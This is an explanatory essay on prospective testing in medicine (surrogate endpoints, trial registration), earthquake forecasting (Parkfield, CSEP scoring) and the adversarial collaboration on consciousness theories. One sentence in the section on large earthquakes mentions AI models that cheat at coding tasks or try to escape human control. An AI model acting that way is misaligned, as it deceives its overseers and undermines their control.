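HIV viral load, the amount of virus in a patient's blood, is one of the best surrogates in medicine. The virus causes the disease, so a drug that keeps viral load low acts on the cause rather than on a sign of damage. In the mid-1990s, doctors began prescribing drug combinations that did this, and deaths from AIDS fell steeply.

Disease-free survival, the time until cancer returns or the patient dies, has also worked well as a surrogate for overall survival in HER2-positive breast cancer, where tumours carry too much of a protein that drives their growth. Across eight trials with 21,480 patients, Buyse and colleagues report a trial-level R² of 0.85 between treatment effects on the two measures, after excluding one outlying trial. Recurrence usually precedes death from cancer, so a drug is less likely to affect one without the other. Using disease-free survival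 could cut the wait for results from about 13 years to six.

Even a good surrogate can stop working. In advanced colorectal cancer, progression-free survival had a trial-level R² of 0.98 with overall survival in ten early trials, but only 0.46 in a later analysis of 22 trials. Patients had gained more treatment options after their cancer progressed, so the time to progression no longer predicted their survival as well.

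A surrogate that works for one kind of drug may also fail for another. Statins lower LDL cholesterol and prevent heart attacks. Torcetrapib lowered it too, but patients who took it with a statin had a 58% higher death rate than those who took the statin alone, according to figures in *Clinical Efficacy and Safety of Ezetimibe on Major Cardiovascular Endpoints*.

### Cancer drugs approved on surrogates

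Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted accelerated approval to some drugs for serious conditions based on a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. Most of these approvals are for cancer drugs. Several groups have studied what happened after approval.

Ian Liu and colleagues studied 46 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 20 of them (43%) had shown a clinical benefit, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024). But the FDA had given regular approval to 29 (63%), so at least nine drugs gained it without meeting the researchers' standard for clinical benefit. Of the other 17 drugs, ten had left the market and seven still had trials under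 way.

Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, counted patients instead of drugs and looked only at survival. They estimate that about 179,000 people on Medicare, the US public insurance for people aged 65 and over, had early access to drugs for 90 uses that gained accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. Only 45% of them received a drug for a use in which trials showed longer survival. Results in Europe look no better. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* found substantial benefit for 3 of the 18 medicines scored on a standard scale.

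A drug without a proven survival benefit may still help, for example by relieving symptoms, and some trials are too small to detect a modest survival gain. Naci and colleagues estimate that older Americans gained about 76,000 years of life from early approval, though three approvals accounted for 68% of that. Acting on an unreliable surrogate can therefore be worthwhile when a few successes are very large, provided somebody later identifies the failures.

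These follow-ups show how often drugs that pass on the surrogate actually help patients, but not how many of the drugs that fail on it would have helped, because companies usually abandon those drugs without measuring survival.

The FDA is relying more heavily on surrogates. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study of 385 US cancer drug approvals. Between 2006–2010 and 2021–2025, the share based mainly on overall survival fell from 40% to 18.7%, while the share based on response rate, which measures how many tumours shrink, rose from 10% to 42.6%. Most of the recent approvals based on surrogates were regular approvals, which, unlike accelerated ones, do not require a confirmatory trial.

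### Registering trials in advance

Trial registration is medicine's form of preregistration. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers state their main and secondary outcomes. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared large trials from before and after the registry's introduction. It covered 55 trials of drugs or supplements for heart disease that the NHLBI had funded at more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. All the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

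One possible explanation is that the later trials stopped relying on surrogates. Kaplan and Irvin list each trial's main outcome, which makes it possible to check. In this count, clinical outcomes are events such as deaths, heart attacks and strokes, and surrogates are measures such as blood pressure or the width of an artery:

| Published | Benefit on a clinical outcome | Benefit on a surrogate | All trials with a benefit |
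|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 7 of 14 | 10 of 16 | 17 of 30 |
| 2000 or later | 1 of 21 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 25 |

A few trials are hard to classify, but reclassifying one or two would not change the overall result. The later trials used far fewer surrogate outcomes, but the success rate also fell from 50% to 5% among trials that measured clinical outcomes.

Kaplan and Irvin consider several other explanations. A similar share of the earlier and later trials used a placebo (60% and 64%), so the later ones did not face tougher comparisons. Industry contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, but that should have made positive results more common. They also doubt that researchers had run out of promising drugs, because regulators had already approved all the treatments. They find improvements in ordinary heart care a more plausible explanation, since a new treatment has less to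 add when patients are already doing well. The NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

The best evidence for registration comes from the other outcomes in the later trials. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure that was not the main outcome. If their investigators had been free to make that measure the main outcome, 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported success, depending on whether the two trials that succeeded on their main outcome were among the twelve. That is close to the rate before 2000.

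But registration cannot have shaped most of these trials from the start. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its investigators had registered it before publication, and 18 of the 25 had begun before 2000. One began in 1991 and was published in 2005. For such trials, registration could at most have discouraged investigators from switching outcomes near the end. Because every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, the comparison also cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the drop.

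Registration also depends on somebody comparing the published paper with the plan. In 2015 and 2016, Ben Goldacre and colleagues at the University of Oxford made this comparison for 67 new trials in five leading medical journals. In 58 of them, they found discrepancies serious enough for a correction letter, such as missing outcomes or new ones not declared as new. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters.

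## Earthquake forecasting: predictions registered before the event

Earthquake forecasters register the forecast itself, rather than a plan as medical researchers do, and software scores it against later earthquakes. They began doing this after a long series of disputes about earthquake prediction, including one over a prediction that failed publicly.

### The Parkfield prediction

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck the San Andreas fault near Parkfield, in central California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, predicted that the next one would come around the start of 1988, and gave a 95% chance that it would come before 1993. The US Geological Survey (USGS), where they worked, passed the warning on to the state after a national council of experts endorsed it.

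The gaps between the earthquakes averaged about 22 years, but they were not very regular: 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. Bakun and Lindh explained the last two by supposing that a smaller shock had set off the 1934 earthquake a decade early, after which the fault returned to its schedule. They then left 1934 out and fitted a line to the other five dates:

year of earthquake = 1836.2 + 21.71 × its number in the series

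This gives early 1988 for the seventh earthquake, with a 95% range of 5.2 years either way. The range is so narrow partly because the calculation left out the date that fitted worst.

The earthquake came on 28 September 2004. It had the predicted magnitude and broke the predicted stretch of fault. But the rupture ran in the opposite direction to the previous three, and it had no foreshock like those that came 17 minutes before the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes, according to the California Integrated Seismic Network's *Comparison with the forecast*.

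Savage (1991), in *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*, calculated before the deadline that without the special explanation for 1934, the probability of an earthquake between 1985 and 1993 was about 60%, plus or minus 20 points. The chance of no earthquake in that window was 5% under Bakun and Lindh's model and about 40% under Savage's, so the missed deadline was strong evidence against Bakun and Lindh's model and cut the odds in its favour by a factor of eight. Someone who had thought the two models equally likely should have lowered the probability of Bakun and Lindh's from 50% to 11%. An earthquake on time would have raised it only to 61%, because Savage's model also made one likely.

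Bakun and Lindh had given a date, so it was clear that they had missed it. But Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argue that the prediction was too vague in several important respects, and that an earthquake fitting its general description was reasonably likely to happen by chance. They also complain that official hazard calculations still use modified versions of the underlying theory, which says that a section of fault repeatedly produces similar earthquakes. The new versions have more adjustable parameters and are harder to refute, so in Lakatos's terms, seismologists had kept the theory's hard core and enlarged its protective belt.

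The prediction did lead to a good test of whether earthquakes give warning signs. Because researchers expected an earthquake there, they had surrounded the fault with instruments that measured strain, water levels in wells, and electric and magnetic fields. Many hoped to detect a warning sign in the hours or days before the earthquake. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake* (Harris and Arrowsmith, 2006) reports that the instruments recorded nothing statistically unusual before what was then the best-recorded earthquake in the world. They would probably have detected a large warning sign, so its absence counts against the idea that earthquakes of this size always give one.

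But forecasters waited 19 years for one earthquake on one fault. To learn faster, they needed to make predictions for many places at once and agree beforehand on what would count as success.

### Handing over the forecast

The Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) experiment did this for California. *Implications of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models test of earthquake forecasts*, by Sachs, Lee and colleagues, calls it the first competitive comparison of prospective earthquake forecasts. Research teams submitted 19 forecasts for the five years from January 2006 to December 2010. Thirteen covered only mainshocks, and six also included aftershocks.

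The organisers divided California and its surroundings into 7,682 cells, each about 10 km across, and divided magnitudes from 4.95 upwards into steps of 0.1. For each combination of cell and magnitude, a team had to state how many earthquakes it expected in five years, usually a tiny fraction of one. A forecast for the whole region therefore contained about 315,000 numbers. Everyone agreed in advance to use one official earthquake catalogue, so nobody could later dispute whether an earthquake had been large enough or close enough to count.

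One team found errors in its forecast after the experiment began. The organisers accepted a corrected version, but scored it only on earthquakes after the date of the correction and kept the faulty original in the competition.

In 2007 the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) took over the experiment and extended it to other regions. By 2018 it had testing centres in California, New Zealand, Japan and Europe, and was testing more than 400 models and model versions. Some models produce a new forecast every day, so their developers submit the code, and the centre runs it on the latest data without their involvement. In *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability*, Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues (2018) say that modellers must specify their forecasts "with zero degrees of freedom".

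CSEP insists on prospective tests because weaker tests let modellers' knowledge of the outcome influence their forecasts. In a retrospective test, modellers compare a forecast with past earthquakes, perhaps the same ones they used to build it. In a pseudo-prospective test, they build the model on data up to some past date and test it on what came next. Strader, Schneider and Schorlemmer (2017), in *Prospective and retrospective evaluation of five-year earthquake forecast models for California*, point out that the modellers may already know about the later earthquakes and may have unknowingly let this influence their choices.

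### How the scoring works

The number test compares the total number of earthquakes with the forecast total. If a forecast adds up to 20 earthquakes and they occur independently, there should usually be between 12 and 29, and the forecast fails if the count is outside that range. But earthquakes trigger other earthquakes, so real totals vary more than this, and CSEP now also uses a version of the test with a wider range.

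The spatial test compares the forecast with where the earthquakes happened, regardless of how many there were. A computer uses the forecast to generate thousands of simulated sets of earthquakes and calculates how probable each set's locations are under the forecast. If the real locations are less probable than those in 95% of the simulated sets, the forecast fails.

These tests compare a forecast with reality. To compare it with another forecast, researchers calculate its information gain per earthquake over a reference model:

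gain = average of ln(rate in the new forecast ÷ rate in the reference) + (total in the reference − total in the new forecast) ÷ number of earthquakes

They average over the cells and magnitudes where earthquakes occurred. The second term penalises a forecast that gets high rates there by predicting more earthquakes everywhere.

Suppose two forecasts both predict four earthquakes in total, so that the second term is zero, and four earthquakes occur:

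| Earthquake | Rate in the reference | Rate in the new forecast | Ratio | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 3 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 | −2.30 |

The logarithms add up to 0.18, so the gain is about 0.05 per earthquake. After the first three earthquakes, the gain per earthquake was 0.83, but the fourth struck where the new forecast had put a very low rate, which removed almost all of that gain. The ratios multiply to 1.2, so by Bayes' rule the four earthquakes together raise the odds of the new forecast against the reference by only a fifth.

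### The simple benchmark and the hybrids

The most informative forecast in the RELM experiment came from HKJ, a simple model by Agnès Helmstetter, Yan Kagan and David Jackson. They made a smoothed map of where earthquakes of magnitude 2 and above had occurred since 1981, most of them too small to do damage. The model forecasts high rates of larger earthquakes where there have been many small ones. It did better than models that used maps of faults or satellite measurements of how the ground is deforming.

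David Rhoades and colleagues then tried to improve on HKJ by combining it with the other RELM models. Each hybrid multiplied the HKJ rate in a cell by a factor that depended on another model's rate there. They chose the factors to fit the earthquakes of 2006–2010 and reduced the scores to allow for the number of fitted parameters. Most of the hybrids still appeared better than HKJ.

They submitted 16 hybrids to CSEP, and Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*, scored them on the 40 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more between 2011 and 2020. Three hybrids that had looked promising did much worse:

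| HKJ combined with a model based on | Gain over HKJ, 2006–2010 (retrospective) | Gain over HKJ, 2011–2020 (prospective) |
|---|---|---|
| Movements of the Earth's crust and faults | about 0.25 | −0.42 |
| Areas where earthquake activity fluctuates strongly | about 0.25 | −0.71 |
| Ground strain in southern California | about 0.5 | −0.68 |

A gain of 0.5 means that, per earthquake, the forecast gave the observed earthquakes about 1.6 times the likelihood that HKJ did. A gain of −0.68 means it gave them about half the likelihood. None of the 16 hybrids was significantly better than HKJ.

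Each of these hybrids had only three fitted parameters, and Rhoades and colleagues had used a standard correction for them. The correction was not enough, probably because they had only 31 earthquakes to fit for the whole of California and 22 for the south. Some of the later earthquakes also struck where the second model had a low rate. The hybrid had reduced the HKJ rate further there, so it lost heavily, as in the fourth row of the worked example.

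The decade may also have been unusual. No large earthquakes occurred on the major known faults, which could have favoured HKJ over models that use information about faults. Bayona and colleagues suggest that those models may do better once such earthquakes occur. This could be an excuse, but later earthquakes can test it because the forecasts are on file and nobody can change them.

HKJ was the best forecast available, but like the other 21 in the study, it predicted too many earthquakes and failed the standard number test. It failed the spatial test too, so it was also wrong about where earthquakes would occur. A ranking alone would not have revealed either error.

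### A global model against local ones

Seismologists have more detailed data for California, New Zealand and Italy than for most of the world, so one would expect models built for those regions to beat a global one. Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2023), in *Are Regionally Calibrated Seismicity Models More Informative than Global Models?*, tested this on earthquakes from 2014 to 2021. The global model, GEAR1, combines a smoothed map of past earthquakes with measurements of ground strain. They compared it with 19 regional models:

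| Region | Earthquakes | Regional models | Rank of the global model | Largest difference reported at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 38 | 4 | 2nd | HKJ ahead of the global model by about 1.0 |
| New Zealand | 47 | 3 | 1st | Global model ahead of the national hazard model by about 0.5 |
| Italy | 11 | 12 | 3rd | Best regional model ahead of the global model by about 0.7 |

The New Zealand result is less surprising because the comparison partly measured the value of newer data. The global model used data up to 2013, including a cluster of earthquakes in Cook Strait that year, while the regional models had data only up to 2006. Some of the later earthquakes struck in the same area as that cluster.

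The Italian ranking is unstable. An earlier test, covering 2009–2014, put three different models at the top. Eleven of the earthquakes in that test came from a single sequence in 2012 and strongly influenced the result. Bayona and colleagues recommend more testing to find out how long an experiment must run before its rankings stabilize.

### Fifty thousand next-day forecasts

CSEP also tested models that update every day. Most of them use the fact that one earthquake can trigger others, which can trigger more. In the days after a large earthquake, these models can give probabilities hundreds of times higher than those from a model that never changes. Schorlemmer and colleagues report that the measured gains during major aftershock sequences agree with theory.

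Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts*, published more than 50,000 of these forecasts for California, which CSEP's computers had produced between August 2007 and August 2018. They count 25 models from nine research groups. A 2026 analysis, *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*, covers 27 models and scores them against 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. The results depended on which part of the forecast it tested:

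| Part of the forecast | Models consistent with the observed earthquakes |
|---|---|
| Number | About a quarter |
| Location | About two-thirds |
| Magnitude | 95% |

The 95% pass rate on the magnitude test is probably the least impressive of these figures. In nearly every region, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each increase of one in magnitude, and forecasters have known this for decades. Bayona and colleagues left the magnitude test out of their study of hybrid models because all the models used this relationship, so the test could not distinguish between them. If most of the next-day models also used it, that many would have passed even without any new insight.

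Newer models and models that used smaller earthquakes did best in the 2026 analysis. This is good evidence that the field is improving, because CSEP produced the forecasts before the earthquakes happened. Few other fields without direct experimental feedback could offer such evidence.

Developers can compare new models with those in the database, but they already know which earthquakes occurred in those years, which the developers of the older models did not. Serafini, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of 10 Years of UCERF3-ETAS Next-day Forecasts*, found that a newer model from the USGS and its partners beat every model in the database in most periods. They describe this evaluation as retrospective, so the newer model still has to be tested on future earthquakes.

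Running such an experiment also takes maintenance. Some of the daily forecasts are permanently lost because the computer system failed, and CSEP had to retire one well-known model over a software licence.

### Large earthquakes are rare

Forecasts are tested mostly on earthquakes that don't destroy buildings, although people mostly want forecasts of the destructive ones. If earthquakes become ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude, a region with 40 earthquakes of about magnitude 5 or more in a decade should have about 0.4 of magnitude 7 or more. California had one that large between 2011 and 2020. At the expected rate, collecting 40 of them would take about 1,000 years.

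The number of earthquakes in a test matters a great deal. If a forecast has a true gain of 0.25 per earthquake over its rival, forty independent earthquakes would typically multiply the odds in its favour by about 22,000, but a single earthquake would multiply them by only about 1.3. Even magnitude 5 earthquakes are rare enough to be a problem in short tests. The supplement to the 2026 analysis by Bayona, Serafini and colleagues also compares models on earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more, but there were only seven in one period and six in another, and the scores fluctuated widely at the start of each period.

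Schorlemmer and colleagues say that meaningful tests of ideas about large earthquakes within one region could take decades or centuries. Their main remedy is to test models worldwide. This worked well for GEAR1, a global hybrid model. Its developers fitted it to 1,085 earthquakes of magnitude 5.95 or more, and it continued to forecast better than either of its components over the next 651. The Californian hybrids were fitted to only 22 or 31 earthquakes.

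Global testing helps only if large earthquakes follow similar rules in different places. CSEP also plans to test the parts of a long-term model separately and to use historical records and geological traces of ancient earthquakes, though this evidence allows only retrospective tests. Its researchers also want to find the shortest useful length for an experiment, because waiting 50 years to score a 50-year forecast is impractical.

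There are too few large earthquakes to test forecasts of them properly, so forecasters have to assume that a model that forecasts moderate earthquakes well will also forecast large ones well. Schorlemmer and colleagues consider it an open question whether large earthquakes are fundamentally different. A registry of predictions about AI misbehaviour would have the same problem, because it would soon collect plenty of data on models that cheat at coding tasks but very little on models that try to escape human control.

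### The choice of reference

A model's gain depends on the reference model it is compared with. In California, the global model had a gain of about −1.0 against HKJ but positive gains against the other three regional models. A developer free to choose the reference could make almost any model look good.

This has happened outside CSEP. *EarthquakeNPP* (2024) describes a series of papers that used neural networks to forecast earthquakes. They compared the networks with one another, or with simple models that used either the times or the locations of earthquakes, but not both. They did not include the kind of model that seismologists have long used for aftershocks, which combines the two. The neural networks could therefore appear to improve from paper to paper without anyone knowing whether they forecast as well as existing methods.

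CSEP's researchers usually choose a reference model that is hard to beat. Bayona (2023) compared the next-day models with HKJ because it had been the most informative unchanging model for California in 15 years of prospective testing. But a model that updates every day should beat an unchanging one during an aftershock sequence, so HKJ is easier to beat than its record suggests. *A Decade of Prospective Evaluations of 1-Day Seismicity Forecasts for California* (Bayona, Herrmann and colleagues, 2023) compared the next-day models with an early aftershock model instead. The supplement to the 2026 analysis compares every model with every other. Because the forecasts are public, anyone can repeat the scoring with a different reference.

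### Forecasting without understanding

HKJ does not model faults, friction or how stress builds up. Its success shows that small earthquakes are a good guide to where moderate ones will happen, but it does not explain why. HKJ would also give no warning if the pattern were about to change.

The results are still useful, because a government deciding how strong buildings should be needs a reliable map more than an explanation. Developers of California's official long-term forecast adopted HKJ's way of smoothing small earthquakes, and Italy's civil protection agency receives forecasts from a combination of models that CSEP has tested.

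For researchers who want an explanation, CSEP proposes experiments that test particular hypotheses. One example is whether a large earthquake makes another nearby less likely by releasing stress, or more likely by triggering aftershocks. The two hypotheses imply different forecasts, so scoring those forecasts against later earthquakes could provide evidence for one over the other.

CSEP has also tested models that calculate how each earthquake changes the stress on the rock around it. The first generation did poorly on the aftershocks of the 1992 Landers earthquake in California, and statistical models were substantially more informative. A second generation did much better on the 2010–2012 earthquakes around Canterbury in New Zealand, and Schorlemmer and colleagues call the results encouraging. However, both tests were retrospective, as was the test in which the Californian hybrids had looked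 better than HKJ.

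## Consciousness research: rivals who design the test together

Seismologists who disagree about a forecast can agree on scoring rules and wait for earthquakes. Consciousness researchers have more trouble agreeing on what would count as evidence. They want to know how brain activity gives rise to experiences such as feeling pain or seeing a rainbow. They can record the brain activity, but no instrument detects the experience, so they usually rely on what people report.

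Consciousness researchers have many theories, and until recently each camp mostly tested its own. Mudrik (2025) cites a study showing that an experiment's methods predict which theory it will support, regardless of its results. If so, those experiments provided little feedback. In 2018, researchers began planning an adversarial collaboration between supporters of two rival theories.

### Kahneman's experience

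The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term "adversarial collaboration", though others had tried something similar in 1988. His own experience of it began when he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. As Kahneman recalls in *Adversarial Collaboration*, he would design an experiment, and she would agree beforehand that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When he got that result, she needed only minutes to find a plausible way to reconcile the two. When she designed a test of his view, he did the same. He called this sudden cleverness the "15 IQ point benefit".

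Kahneman thinks people do this in good faith. Before the test, defending their theory against a bad result would mean inventing an extra assumption. That is hard to do for a result that might never happen, so they provisionally accept that the test is fair. Once they know the result, they can find the assumption much more easily by working backwards, and they come to believe that their only mistake was agreeing to the test.

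His later collaborations used more safeguards. For one dispute, he and his opponent chose an arbiter they both trusted, who recorded each side's predictions. They also accepted in advance that the first study would be inconclusive and that each side could then propose another experiment.

All three of Kahneman's experimental collaborations produced messy results, and both sides had made wrong predictions. He was disappointed at first but came to see this as an advantage. Researchers unknowingly choose experiments likely to support their own theory, while an opponent looks for experiments the theory might fail, so an opponent is a good person to design a severe test in Mayo's sense.

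Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed 29 participants from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and the rest said it was complicated. Nobody said the results had favoured their opponent's view more than their own. Most thought the research was better than their other work, and 27 would consider doing it again. But everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a collaboration, so the survey probably makes the method look better than it is.

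### Two theories of consciousness

According to global neuronal workspace theory, the brain processes much information unconsciously, in separate local circuits. Information becomes conscious when a widely connected network of neurons amplifies it and broadcasts it across the brain, where many other processes can use it. Supporters call this sudden amplification "ignition". They think the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is an important part of the network.

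Integrated information theory (IIT) starts from experience instead of the brain. Its supporters list properties they think every experience has, such as being unified, and ask what a physical system would need in order to have them. They conclude that a system is conscious to the extent that it influences itself as a whole, in ways its separate parts could not. They measure this with a quantity called phi. They think phi is probably highest in the back of the brain, because the neurons there have dense, grid-like connections.

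Both theories therefore have a core claim about what consciousness is and an add-on claim about which parts of the brain produce it. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, say that neither core claim is easy to test directly. For example, nobody can currently calculate phi for a whole human brain. So their study, Cogitate, tested the add-on claims, where the theories disagree about things researchers can measure.

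### Who did what

Stanislas Dehaene represented workspace theory, and Giulio Tononi, Christof Koch and Melanie Boly represented IIT. They worked with neutral researchers to choose the predictions and design the experiment, and the group preregistered both. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data, with one partial exception. The project's website, ARC-COGITATE, lists Boly as the head of one of the three sites that recorded from electrodes inside the brain, although other people did the recording and the main analysis.

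The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each image stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and faced left, right or forwards. Participants had to spot two particular images in each block, such as one face and one object. The researchers could then check whether a brain signal also appeared for images irrelevant to the task, to avoid mistaking activity related to the task for activity related to experience.

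They used three recording methods, because each has a different weakness:

| Method | What it records | Participants | Used for tuning | Used for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional MRI | Changes in blood oxygen; good on location, poor on timing | 120 | 35 | 73 |
| Magnetoencephalography (MEG) | Magnetic fields outside the head; good on timing, weaker on location | 102 | 32 | 65 |
| Implanted electrodes | Electrical activity inside the brain; good on both, but only where surgeons have placed electrodes | 34 | No split | No split |

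The teams tuned their analysis methods on a third of the usable MRI and MEG data, added the chosen methods to the preregistration, and then applied them to the other two-thirds. This split, shown in the last two columns, guarded against fitting the analysis to noise, much as withholding some years of thermometer records does in climate science.

They did not split the data from implanted electrodes. The participants were epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted the electrodes for medical reasons, so these data were rare and covered different parts of the brain in each patient. The study's most striking result came from these patients, so it lacked the protection of a split.

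### The predictions

The two sides agreed on three predictions for each theory:

| Question | IIT | Workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers find information about what a person sees? | Mainly in the back of the brain, and adding prefrontal activity should not help | In the prefrontal cortex as well |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the person sees the image | Brief bursts in the prefrontal cortex when the image appears and when it disappears |
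| Which areas synchronise their activity? | Areas within the back of the brain, for as long as the person sees the image | The prefrontal cortex and areas that recognise faces or objects, briefly |

They also agreed on what would count as a pass. For the question of location, software had to work out from brain activity both what kind of image a person was seeing and which way it was facing. Success with one pair of categories, such as faces and objects, and with the direction of one category was enough. The group treated the location prediction as critical for workspace theory but not for IIT, which is about how a system affects itself. A region could matter for that even if an outside observer can't read much from it.

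### What passed and what failed

IIT passed the location test. The software distinguished faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy using activity that the implanted electrodes recorded at the back of the brain, and it could also identify which way a face was pointing. Adding prefrontal activity did not improve its accuracy.

Workspace theory did less well. The software used prefrontal activity to distinguish faces from objects with about 70% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. But it could not use prefrontal electrode or MRI data to tell which way a face was pointing. Its accuracy with MEG data was 35%, against 33% for guessing, and that signal may have leaked in from the back of the brain. The participants saw which way each face was pointing, so these results are a problem for the theory, which holds that the prefrontal cortex helps to broadcast everything a person is conscious of.

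IIT passed on timing by the agreed criteria, but only 25 of 657 electrodes in the back of the brain showed activity that lasted as long as the image. Information about which way a face was pointing faded there after half a second, even when the face stayed on the screen for longer.

Workspace theory's prediction clearly failed. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted burst at both the start and the end of an image. The equipment and analysis could detect such a pattern, since it appeared at ten electrodes in visual areas. And 123 of the prefrontal electrodes did respond when an image appeared.

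How much this counts against the theory depends on how widespread the second burst should be. If each of those 123 electrodes independently had a 5% chance of showing it, the chance of finding none would be about 0.2%. With a 1% chance each, it would be 29%. Electrodes in the same patient are not independent, which weakens the result somewhat. But the theory describes ignition as a large, sudden event across much of the brain, so its supporters would find it awkward to argue that the signal is very rare.

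Neither theory passed the synchrony test on the preregistered measure. The researchers then tried another measure, which showed the brief connection with the prefrontal cortex that workspace theory predicted, but not the sustained connection within the back of the brain that IIT predicted. This result is weaker evidence because they added the measure afterwards. The test of IIT was also weak because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas it relied on, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Ferrante and colleagues still call the missing synchrony the most direct challenge to IIT, since they had the best data so far for testing it.

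They gave no overall verdict. On some tests, they let a theory avoid failing if it succeeded on any one feature of the images. This leniency makes the failures more informative than the passes, as with the review in the first odds table that rarely failed anything.

### Both sides claimed support

The supporters of each theory published their own interpretation. IIT's supporters wrote that the results backed their view that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness. They suggested that the synchrony prediction had failed because too few electrodes were in the right places, or because they had specified the wrong range of frequencies. They also complained that the neutral team had departed from the preregistered rule for choosing electrodes. The team had relaxed the rule, but it got similar results using only electrodes that were active during the task.

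*GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* defends workspace theory. It emphasises that ignition did occur when images appeared, regardless of their duration or relevance to the task. It gives the predicted window as 200–800 milliseconds after the image appears, wider than the 300–500 milliseconds in the preregistration. It also objects that participants could clearly see every image, so the study could not test the theory's central claim about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing.

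That is a fair limit on what the study covered, but it doesn't explain the missing second burst. The group had chosen clearly visible images so that nobody could blame a failure on weak signals. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) also describes a second planned experiment, to compare images that people notice with images they miss.

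Outsiders disagreed as well. *The Consciousness of Neuroscience*, a commentary on the first results, concluded: "If IIT did not win, its contender certainly did worse." But in September 2023, a few months after those results came out, more than 100 researchers signed a public letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that presented it as a leading theory that had passed an important test, and argued that the experiment had tested only a few side claims, some of which other theories share. The label would apply, they said, until someone could test the whole theory. They were right that the experiment had tested only side claims of IIT, but it hadn't tested the core of workspace theory either.

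Neither side gave up its theory. Kahneman had predicted this before the results were known, and had also predicted that the theorists would go back on their commitment to take unwelcome results seriously. Lucia Melloni, one of the study's leaders, says in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How Adversarial Collaboration Makes Better Science* that it is "not necessary, not even wanted" for the theorists to change their minds. Kahneman defends the method in a similar way, arguing that everyone except the theorist can eventually see whether a theory is progressing or degenerating in Lakatos's sense. A student choosing a research topic can use the results even if the professors ignore them.

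### The experiment in monkeys and mice

*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further collaboration, on macaques and mice. The researchers will record from individual neurons, which addresses the complaint about sparse electrodes. They will also interfere with the prefrontal cortex, using electrical stimulation in the macaques and light to silence neurons in the mice. If workspace theory is right, this should change the information that researchers can read from areas further back, whereas if IIT is right, that information should survive. This is a stronger test of whether the prefrontal cortex is necessary than the human study, which could only observe activity, but it assumes that the animals consciously perceive the images and sounds.

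In 2023 Melloni and colleagues wrote that workspace theory predicted a burst when an image disappeared, provided that the person noticed. That prediction failed, and the new protocol, by Gibbons and colleagues, lets the theory pass the timing test without the burst. They write that the burst is "not a direct prediction" of the theory, because it depends on whether the participant is aware of the change.

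This is close to what Kahneman predicted, although the condition about noticing is not new. That condition also does little to explain the human result, because the participants were watching a clearly visible image vanish from a screen. Without the published protocol from 2023, it would be much harder to see that the theory's prediction had weakened.

### Rivals that make the same prediction

A theory can also pass a test like this without gaining on its other competitors. Recurrent processing theory, for instance, says that activity looping within sensory areas makes their contents conscious, so it also predicts that researchers will find those contents in the back of the brain. IIT's success there barely changes the odds between the two theories. Some "higher-order" theories share the prediction about the prefrontal cortex, so the poor results there count against them too.

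*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) concludes that the study exposed weaknesses in the field's measurements more than in its theories. Many theories make predictions about the same few quantities, so an experiment can challenge several at once without showing which is best. A new measurement can separate two theories only if they make opposite predictions about it, and for many possible measurements, most theories predict nothing.

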